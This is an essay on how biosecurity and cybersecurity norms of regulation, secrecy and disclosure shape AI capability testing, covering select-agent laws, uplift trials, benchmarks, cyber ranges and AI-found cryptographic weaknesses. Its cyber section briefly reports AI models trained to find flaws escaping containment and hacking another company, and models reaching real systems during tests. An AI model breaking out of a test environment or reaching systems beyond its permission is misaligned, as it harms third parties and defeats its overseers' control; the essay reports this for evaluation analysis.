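AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much to test and how much to reveal. Biologists have long had less freedom, because governments control who may handle dangerous pathogens. After 2001 the United States tightened those controls and also spent far more on research into the same pathogens. That period is a useful precedent for AI because stricter rules made the research harder while more funding encouraged it.

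### Security laws and the price of a paper

In May 1995 an Ohio man with microbiology training and links to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria by pretending that his home was a laboratory. No law barred him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the American controls to this case. Under a 1996 law, the government listed "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and required laboratories to register if they shipped or received one. After the anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, Congress passed two stricter laws, which required laboratories to register even if they only possessed a select agent and required security checks for the people who handled it.

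Dias, Casman and colleagues (2010) tried to measure what the two later laws did to research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola, both select agents, and divided the counts by American research funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. Morse and CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, give the same figures for papers per million dollars. The other columns follow from those figures.

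| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Rise in cost | Rise relative to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times | – |

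Papers on the control became about 1.5 times as expensive, so something was raising costs even where the laws did not apply. Dividing by 1.5 reduces the rise for anthrax from 5.7-fold to 3.7-fold and leaves only a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola. Dias and colleagues put the increase at two- to fivefold, apparently without this adjustment. Graber, in the *Scientific American* podcast *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, incorrectly reported that the figures for the control stayed the same, which would mean that the whole rise for anthrax was specific to restricted pathogens.

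The laws don't fully account for even the adjusted figures. Morse points out that the study ignored the type of research being done. Experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories cost far more than work with bacteria in a dish, and the price of laboratory animals had risen. Universities had also begun requiring scientists to pay more of their salaries from grants, although that probably affected the control too. The sudden growth in funding may also have lowered the number of papers per dollar, because new teams need equipment and training before they publish, and a funder with much more to spend will support some weaker projects. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that they could not match particular grants to particular papers.

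Interviews suggest that the rules slowed researchers down. Casman told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that some scientists needed twice as long to do their work, and that research money was going to guards, walls and security cameras. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had spent research funds on security upgrades. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, told Grant that clearance to enter the most secure laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months to begin training in a less secure laboratory.

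Some of this burden came from employers rather than Congress. Hensley said the army had its own rules on top of the federal ones, and *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* reports that several government agencies added stricter programmes to the legal minimum. Even so, 93.4% of investigators in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

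Despite all this, the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after 2002, and more institutions took part. The funding more than made up for the restrictions. It also attracted new scientists, but many did not stay. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after their degrees. We would also expect young scientists to leave if they need papers to get jobs and each grant in this field produces fewer papers.

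### The bird flu papers

The select-agent laws controlled who could hold a pathogen but not what scientists could publish about it. Publication became the issue in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each found a way to make H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

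In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured publishing both papers in full. One difficulty with withholding details was that nobody had a workable way to send them only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

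The dispute delayed the papers by several months and made them famous, but did not keep their methods secret. It did affect later research. In the month the board reversed itself, the American government issued its first general policy on dual-use research, which required reviews of certain experiments it funded. It is much easier to refuse to fund an experiment than to suppress a finished paper.

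### The American policy of 2026

On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a stricter policy to replace rules from 2024. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary from the health department's preparedness office, explains that the government will no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research or certain risky research abroad. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Before a project can begin, the researcher, the institution and the funding agency must each review it and attest that it falls outside the banned categories. An independent body will also review potentially dangerous research.

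According to ASPR, the policy is not meant to hinder ordinary research or its publication. The summary doesn't mention work done purely on computers, such as testing what a chatbot knows about viruses. The ban seems unlikely to apply to such work, because it creates no organism. It is less clear whether the ban applies if a model proposes a change to a virus and a laboratory then makes the change to see whether the model was right.

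The policy may affect AI testing even where it bans nothing. A university that depends on federal grants could avoid a laboratory study because nobody wants to sign the attestation, which a quiz does not require. A trial funded by philanthropies and companies, like the one by Hong and colleagues, has no federal money to lose, but a federally funded university might still hesitate to host it.

### Why quizzes came first

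AI developers first tested for biological risk with quizzes. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that three public tests were the most common.

The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. It was meant to help researchers develop ways to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and Ho and Berg think many of its questions resemble a science quiz more than real work. LAB-Bench was designed to test whether a model would make a useful research assistant. In one part, the model has to find artificial errors added to published laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg object that a real attacker could look up the correct instructions.

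They consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about danger, because its questions concern practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of the virologists, according to METR.

A quiz is quick to run and makes models easy to compare. Liu and colleagues say a good biosecurity benchmark should be scored automatically and test many models quickly, because new models appear so often. Ho and Berg add that benchmarks are the only biological tests that allow easy comparisons between companies and over time.

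Quizzes also used to be more informative. A low score is reassuring because a model that knows much less than an expert probably can't teach a novice to do the expert's job. A high score is more ambiguous. While models scored below experts, a company could rule out most of the danger with a cheap test and had little reason to pay for a laboratory trial. That changed in early 2025, and the trial by Hong and colleagues began in June. On this view, the early preference for quizzes was sensible, and career incentives aren't needed to explain it. In METR's post on the trial, a writer who helped run it nevertheless argues that it should have happened earlier.

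Newer benchmarks test agents on longer tasks. Liu and colleagues found that every model they tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks, where the experts' average scores ranged from 20% to 33%. They also checked one task in a real laboratory, where a model wrote instructions for a robot that joins pieces of DNA. The model succeeded in all three attempts, a higher rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think it did better because it saw the robot's error messages and could correct its mistakes. A computer test can therefore understate as well as overstate what a model would achieve in practice.

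Safeguards have made outside testing harder. Three recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every attempt at the most sensitive of the three tasks. This is good for safety, but academics can no longer measure the models' underlying ability without the developer's help.

Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 cover ordinary laboratory work. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had changed published instructions to suit their own experiments, then asked models to make the changes. The best of nine models scored 59.2% and the rest between 34.1% and 47.1%, so the test still distinguishes between them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw results, such as ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

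Both benchmarks come from companies that want scientists to use their products, and both measure how much a model helps a legitimate researcher. Many of the same skills would help an attacker. Presenting the work as a test of usefulness may be the easiest way to publish on laboratory skills, because a team can then publish example tasks, attract customers and avoid most arguments about information hazards. But nobody chose the tasks to match the steps an attacker would find hardest.

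### What companies reported in 2025 and 2026

Ho and Berg examined the system cards of eight AI companies in June 2025. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta reported less. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any biological testing. Quiz-style benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

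The other tests were hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some using a model and others only the internet. The threshold for serious concern seemed to be a score five times that of the internet-only group. That group scored 25%, so the group with the model would have needed 125%. This could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range. Ho and Berg accept that companies have to hide some details from attackers, but they doubt that security explains all the vagueness, because the range of a score would not help anyone build a weapon. They also point out that a company has a reason to test lightly or report low abilities, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards that slow it down.

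Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic training. Ho and Berg thought the evidence of danger was weak, but that the decision was largely justified because the danger was still plausible after the tests.

By 2026 the leading companies were also assessing the risk from expert attackers. In June Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

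OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, from November 2026, devotes about 16 pages to biological abilities. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes several tests that differ from the quizzes of 2025:

- **Predicting experiments.** The model estimated whether an experiment would support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- **Inventing methods.** The model developed new ways to make predictions in computational biology, and OpenAI graded accuracy and novelty separately.
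- **Running a simulated laboratory.** An outside company, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a project lasting several weeks the model could complete alone, using harmless organisms in simulation.
- **Thinking of new threats.** Two leading experts on pandemics tried to get dangerous ideas out of a version without safeguards.

These tests are closer to research than a quiz is, and because they use unpublished results, a model cannot have seen the answers in training. But OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result in the simulated laboratory, so a high score need not lead to any action.

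OpenAI did not publish the experts' specific findings because they might draw attention to harmful ideas, which is the attention hazard Bostrom described. It did publish their conclusion that the model was weak at open-ended thinking about threats. That conclusion may well be correct, but a test by two experts with no comparison group can't show how much the model would help someone, and readers can't check what the experts tried. The public gets a reassuring conclusion and the name of the method, which is about what the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers would allow.

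### Trials with novices

Uplift studies test more directly whether a model helps a person do something dangerous. The two most informative public studies with novices had very different results.

| Study and task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: biology questions on a computer | Over 17% correct | About 5% correct | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
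| Hong and colleagues: all three core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 people (5.2%) | 5 of 76 people (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues: a "typical" laboratory task, estimated | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Zhang and colleagues say novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate, but they label the interval around that number an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If the internet-only novices were right 5% of the time, an odds ratio of 4.16 implies about 18% with a model, which fits the reported figure of over 17%. On those figures, accuracy with a model was about three and a half times the internet-only level. That is still a large effect, and the whole interval is well above 1, the value for no effect.

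The benefit disappeared on one task, a long written exercise in virology, where novices with a model averaged 0.534 and those without one averaged 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because everyone received the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. Some of the uplift on other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information faster.

In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit on their main measure. Slightly fewer people completed all three core tasks with a model than without one, but too few succeeded in either group for the comparison to be informative. The interval for the effect runs from a reduction of three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times.

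The trial was too small for a task this hard. When planning it, the team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The 1.42 comes from a statistical model that the team fitted afterwards. It combines the results of all five tasks, allows for differences between tasks and people, and predicts the effect on another task of the same kind. If 10% of novices could do such a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 14% could do it with a language model, with an interval from 7% to 26%. Under the statistical model, the probability of at least some benefit is 85.5%.

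There were other signs of a modest benefit. People with language models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met that standard among people who attended nearly every session, but they were not a random sample of those who started.

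The result surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters predicted 12% success on the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. Both figures were much too high, so the forecasters had underestimated how hard the work was and overestimated the models. The quizzes probably contributed to their optimism.

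Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see the models as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. This fits the view that novices need tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by watching and doing and find hard to put into words.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, offer a different explanation. They studied how participants chose materials for the DNA task, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly. But many of them had ordered several possible materials, and the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41%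 of 29, so the laboratory work may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed.

Many of the mistakes came from the language models, which often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial might find more uplift. The 41% may overstate the success rate that everyone would have had with good advice, because the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

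The trial is an encouraging counterexample to the usual fear that null results go unpublished. The team registered the main measure in advance, found no significant effect and published anyway. But this result was easy for the trial's advisory board to approve. We can't tell whether the board would have allowed an equally detailed paper if the models had made novices four times as likely to succeed.

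Other studies show that recruiting novices for such a trial is easier than expanding the laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared access to an unreleased model with access to the internet across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Organisers invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and the study ended with 527 usable teams. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot, staff observed how participants dealt with the equipment, the AI system and one another while trying to get harmless bacteria to produce a small protein. These observations help explain why people fail, but somebody has to be in the room to make them.

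### No laboratory trials with experts

By mid-2026, no public laboratory trial had tested whether language models help experienced biologists, and none seems to have appeared since. Companies have tested experts on written plans, and the trial that Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed involved novices. Experts matter because someone who already knows how to work in a laboratory might need only a small improvement to cause harm, whereas a novice who becomes 1.42 times as likely to succeed will usually still fail.

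METR gives three reasons why trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are more difficult to recruit. Success is harder to define when the task is to discover something new rather than follow an established method. And the work needs closer oversight, because an expert team might produce something dangerous.

Experts are also harder to divide into similar groups. Hong and colleagues could admit anyone with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and random assignment produced two similar groups. In a trial with only 20 experts, one group could easily end up with the two best virologists, and the result would depend more on them than on the model. Organisers could have each expert do some tasks with a model and some without, as Zhang and colleagues did with novices, but they would then need several equally difficult tasks, each of which might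 take weeks.

The absence of public trials is fairly good evidence that few people have run large laboratory trials with novices. It is much weaker evidence about what governments have done with experts. A finding that a model had helped skilled virologists would be among the most hazardous results in the field, and a company or government would probably keep it private.

### Cost, law, secrecy and academic reward

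Time is a greater obstacle to laboratory trials than money, because companies release models too quickly to wait for a trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, so the $25 million that Open Philanthropy spent on agent benchmarks could have paid for 13 such trials. METR adds that most of the costs are fixed, so testing a second model in the same trial would be fairly cheap.

METR suggests running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the quizzes still predict what people can do. Between trials, companies would rely on the quizzes. If a trial found a problem, they could tighten the model's safeguards. This would not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer can't take back the copies.

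The law mainly explains what kind of trial people run. Making real weapons is banned, and the select-agent rules would make even legitimate work with a listed pathogen slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues avoided those rules by using a harmless, unlisted virus. The rules don't stop other teams from doing the same, so they can't explain why so few have. The history of anthrax research also suggests that enough funding can outweigh heavy regulation, at least as measured by the number of papers.

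Secrecy explains the lack of published detail better than it explains the lack of trials. OpenAI measured the risk in its exercise with pandemic experts but withheld most of the findings. The same may be true of some government work. But Hong and colleagues published their methods, success rates and statistical analysis, which shows that a team can run a trial with harmless materials and report it fully.

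The influence of academic rewards is harder to prove, although benchmarks do fit the academic system better. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues and the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues both appeared at major machine-learning conferences, whereas the laboratory trial came out as a preprint. Machine-learning conferences also publish very few biorisk papers, which is consistent with such an influence, but biologists may publish elsewhere.

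The best evidence that poor academic reward limits these trials may be that the two laboratory studies with novices described here came from a non-profit and a national laboratory, not from university biology departments. Those departments already have teaching laboratories, trained supervisors and a supply of beginners, and 81% of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were undergraduates. A department could add a comparison of students with and without language models to an introductory course for much less than $1.9 million. Some academics would probably do this if they got more credit for it, but they would also need developers to supply models without the usual refusals. If several departments had that access and almost none of them ran a trial, poor academic reward would become a much more convincing explanation.

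## Cybersecurity: a field that learned to publish weaknesses

Security researchers who find a way into popular software usually publish the details once the maker has had time to fix the flaw. They may get a conference talk, a cash reward or a job out of it. Biologists who learn how to make a virus more dangerous, by contrast, have good reason to keep quiet. People in security argued for decades before they settled on their customs for disclosing flaws, which now affect how people test whether AI models can hack.

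### From secrecy to deadlines

In the 1980s, people who found software flaws mostly told the maker or shared the details on private mailing lists for trusted administrators. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the American government funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of flaws and passed them to software makers. CERT usually published nothing until a fix was ready, so customers didn't know about the flaw and the maker could ignore the report for months, though attackers might find the flaw themselves.

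Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which means publishing every detail of a flaw immediately. Many used Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. They argued that customers could not protect themselves from flaws they had never heard of, and that embarrassment would make companies act. Critics replied that the posts gave instructions to people who could never have found the flaws themselves.

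Most researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the product's maker and set a date for publishing it. CERT adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, has given makers 90 days since 2014. These deadlines prevent makers from delaying publication indefinitely, as they could under the older custom.

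Researchers also gained ways to earn credit and money by finding flaws. In 1995 Netscape offered rewards for finding flaws in its web browser, and such "bug bounties" spread widely after 2010. Speakers at DEF CON and Black Hat, two hacker conferences that began in the 1990s, build reputations by showing how they broke something. Since 1999 a public catalogue has given each known flaw a number, so researchers can list their discoveries on a CV as academics list papers. The law was slower to adjust, and in 2008 a court temporarily barred three MIT students from presenting flaws in Boston's transit fare system at DEF CON.

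### What disclosure does to patches and attacks

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined how quickly software makers released patches. Once a flaw became public, a maker that had not yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Disclosure can also help attackers. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attackers. When a software maker patched a flaw that was not yet public, attacks on it jumped and then declined, presumably because attackers studied the patch to find the flaw. Attacks fell after patches for flaws that were already public.

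In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These attacks went on for about ten months on average, so the lack of disclosure had not protected the victims. But after disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Whether disclosure does more good than harm depends on how quickly makers write patches and customers install them. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that disclosures and hacking campaigns had barely reduced the amount of important infrastructure left online. This is only indirect evidence about patching speed, because a machine can be online and fully patched. But owners who leave industrial equipment exposed after repeated warnings may well be slow to install patches too.

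### Why hacking suits AI evaluation

A hacking test can be much closer to the real danger than a biology test that uses a harmless virus, because the target can run the same software as a real company. Success is also easy to check. Testers can hide a random code on a protected machine and ask a model to retrieve it. If the model returns the right code, it got in, so no expert has to grade the attempt. Testers can also run the same test on several models overnight.

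Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, but testers may attack machines they own, which is safe only if the test network is properly closed off. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes a case in which AI trained to look for security flaws hacked another company. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. They mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Containment will probably make these tests more expensive as models improve.

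Testers whose model finds a flaw in real software can report it, wait for the patch and then publish. This makes alarming results much easier to publish than in biology. But the patch removes only that flaw, and the model remains just as able to find others. The company that makes the model can limit how that ability is used by adding safeguards or restricting access, but it can't remove the ability with a patch.

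### From puzzles to real software

The simplest cyber tests are quizzes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes these from practical tests, many of which come from capture-the-flag contests. Players in these contests break into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Hackers had held such contests for decades before researchers turned them into benchmarks such as Cybench, so the puzzles already had automatic scoring.

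The contest challenges used to test AI models came with published solutions, because players like to explain how they won. A model may have read a solution in training or may look it up during the test. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes two responses. Milner and colleagues read logs of what AI agents did, to separate real break-ins from copied answers. CTFusion uses live competitions, for which fewer solutions exist.

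A model can score much higher on old security flaws than on new ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. OpenAI made the new version because the old one no longer distinguished between models. The model may have remembered some of the older flaws, but the newer ones may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole 61-point gap.

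Other benchmarks use real software. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of a known flaw and the program's code, and has to demonstrate the flaw. FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
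|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither model solved the elite challenges, and among the other levels, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the easy one. The labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, so a government that wanted to know how close models were to the elite level could not simply extend the trend from the other three levels.

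The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Newer models then exceeded even the faster projection.

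### Simulated company networks

A security puzzle usually has one target, but an attacker in a company's network has to move between machines, recover from mistakes and decide what to try next. Testers measure these abilities on a cyber range, a simulated network they can attack safely.

The Last Ones, one of the AI Security Institute's ranges, imitates a small, weakly defended company and has 32 steps. The institute reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

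AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a planted weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy did not. Testers gave the models only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems.

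*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20, so twelve successes out of twelve do not mean that the model would always succeed. But luck can't explain the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also saw the new models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges.

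*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test's conditions, several of which limit what the result implies about a real company.

| Condition | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| The computers had automatic protection, but no human or AI security team responded to the attack | Made success easier |
| An error in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended | Made success easier |
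| A Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and security updates dated from before September 2026 | Made success easier |
| The models' safeguards were off | Shows what the models can do, but not what a member of the public could get them to do |
| The network was small, with no real users, cloud identity services or old equipment | Unclear, because most companies have all three |
| The models worked without human help on a limited budget | Made success harder |

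The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these. An intruder who spends 15 hours in a well-run company's network may set off an alarm and lose access, but the models on this range could make easily detected mistakes and carry on.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so it is better evidence for the second ability than for the first.

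The range took five months to build, and two models saturated it at the first attempt. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the results came out. The models still differ in time and cost, with the newer one needing less than half as much of each, but AISI will need a harder range to find out what they cannot do.

### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message came from its apparent sender. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that a team including researchers at the university and the Dutch research institute CWI designed it to resist future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review.

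Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to reach its intended security, and short keys had been part of its appeal.

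Anthropic told the designers in June. On 28 July it published a full paper with demonstration code and informed NIST's public mailing list, so the designers had at least four weeks' notice.

Disclosure worked well here partly because the case was easy. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to install a patch. NIST runs its contest in public so that people will attack the candidates, and in an earlier contest someone completely broke another candidate in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher already in use, but doesn't answer. A 90-day deadline might be much too short, because banks, phone makers and governments would all have to replace the cipher.

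The same announcement includes a result on AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers. Claude found a way to speed up the best known attack by 200 to 800 times, but only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. An attacker would also need to have 2^105 chosen messages encrypted, which is impossible in practice. Cryptographers often study weakened ciphers like this one as a kind of proxy task, and they can publish a good result without putting anyone at risk.

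Publication was an explicit goal of the AES work. When Claude proposed switching to a different cipher, the researcher told it to keep going until it found something worth publishing. Claude produced the attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, called the two results "very different in quality". The shared announcement gave them similar prominence.

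### What testers measure less

Research on cyber tests has grown large enough to have its own reviews. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* reports that Happe and Cito reviewed 19 studies and recommended better test environments, comparisons and measures of success. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review that compares the main benchmarks, warns against treating a model's test score as a measure of real-world risk. A score doesn't account for who would use the model, what they would attack or how well the victims could respond.

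Defended networks are the most obvious gap. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its ranges have lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automatic protection but still had no security team. Irregular includes evasion in a set of 22 short, well-defined tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. But a short task can't show whether a model could stay hidden from a security team for 15 hours. Human defenders would be expensive because they would have to be on duty for every run, and the results would depend on who was working. AI defenders would be cheaper, but testers would have to show that they behaved like a real security team.

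Fraud and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) also get less attention than hacking. Zero Energy had no users for a model to deceive. Bengio and colleagues find good evidence that criminals use AI for scams and fraud, but little systematic data on how common or harmful this is. Fraud was among the most common kinds of incident in the news reports that Zhang, Ye and colleagues collected.

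Some parts of fraud can be scored automatically. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers and counted clicks. Emails written entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. Counting clicks was easy, but the team had to recruit people and get ethical approval to deceive them. Clicks also don't measure how many people would go on to lose money, and researchers can't ethically let that happen to find out.

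*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI, says that current evaluations focus mainly on offensive abilities and calls for tests of defensive ones. A newer study, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, shows one way to do this. It uses flaws whose solutions were not public and gives separate scores for attack, repair and further attacks after a repair.

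A society's defense depends only partly on how well models write patches, because people also have to check, release and install them. Anthropic says language models already find so many bugs that the people who sort, verify and fix them struggle to keep up. Useful measures would include how long software makers take to confirm a bug report and how many customers are still unprotected a month after a patch comes out, but a model developer can't measure either on its own computers.

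Evidence about harm in actual incidents is also thin and can change quickly. In September 2026 Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

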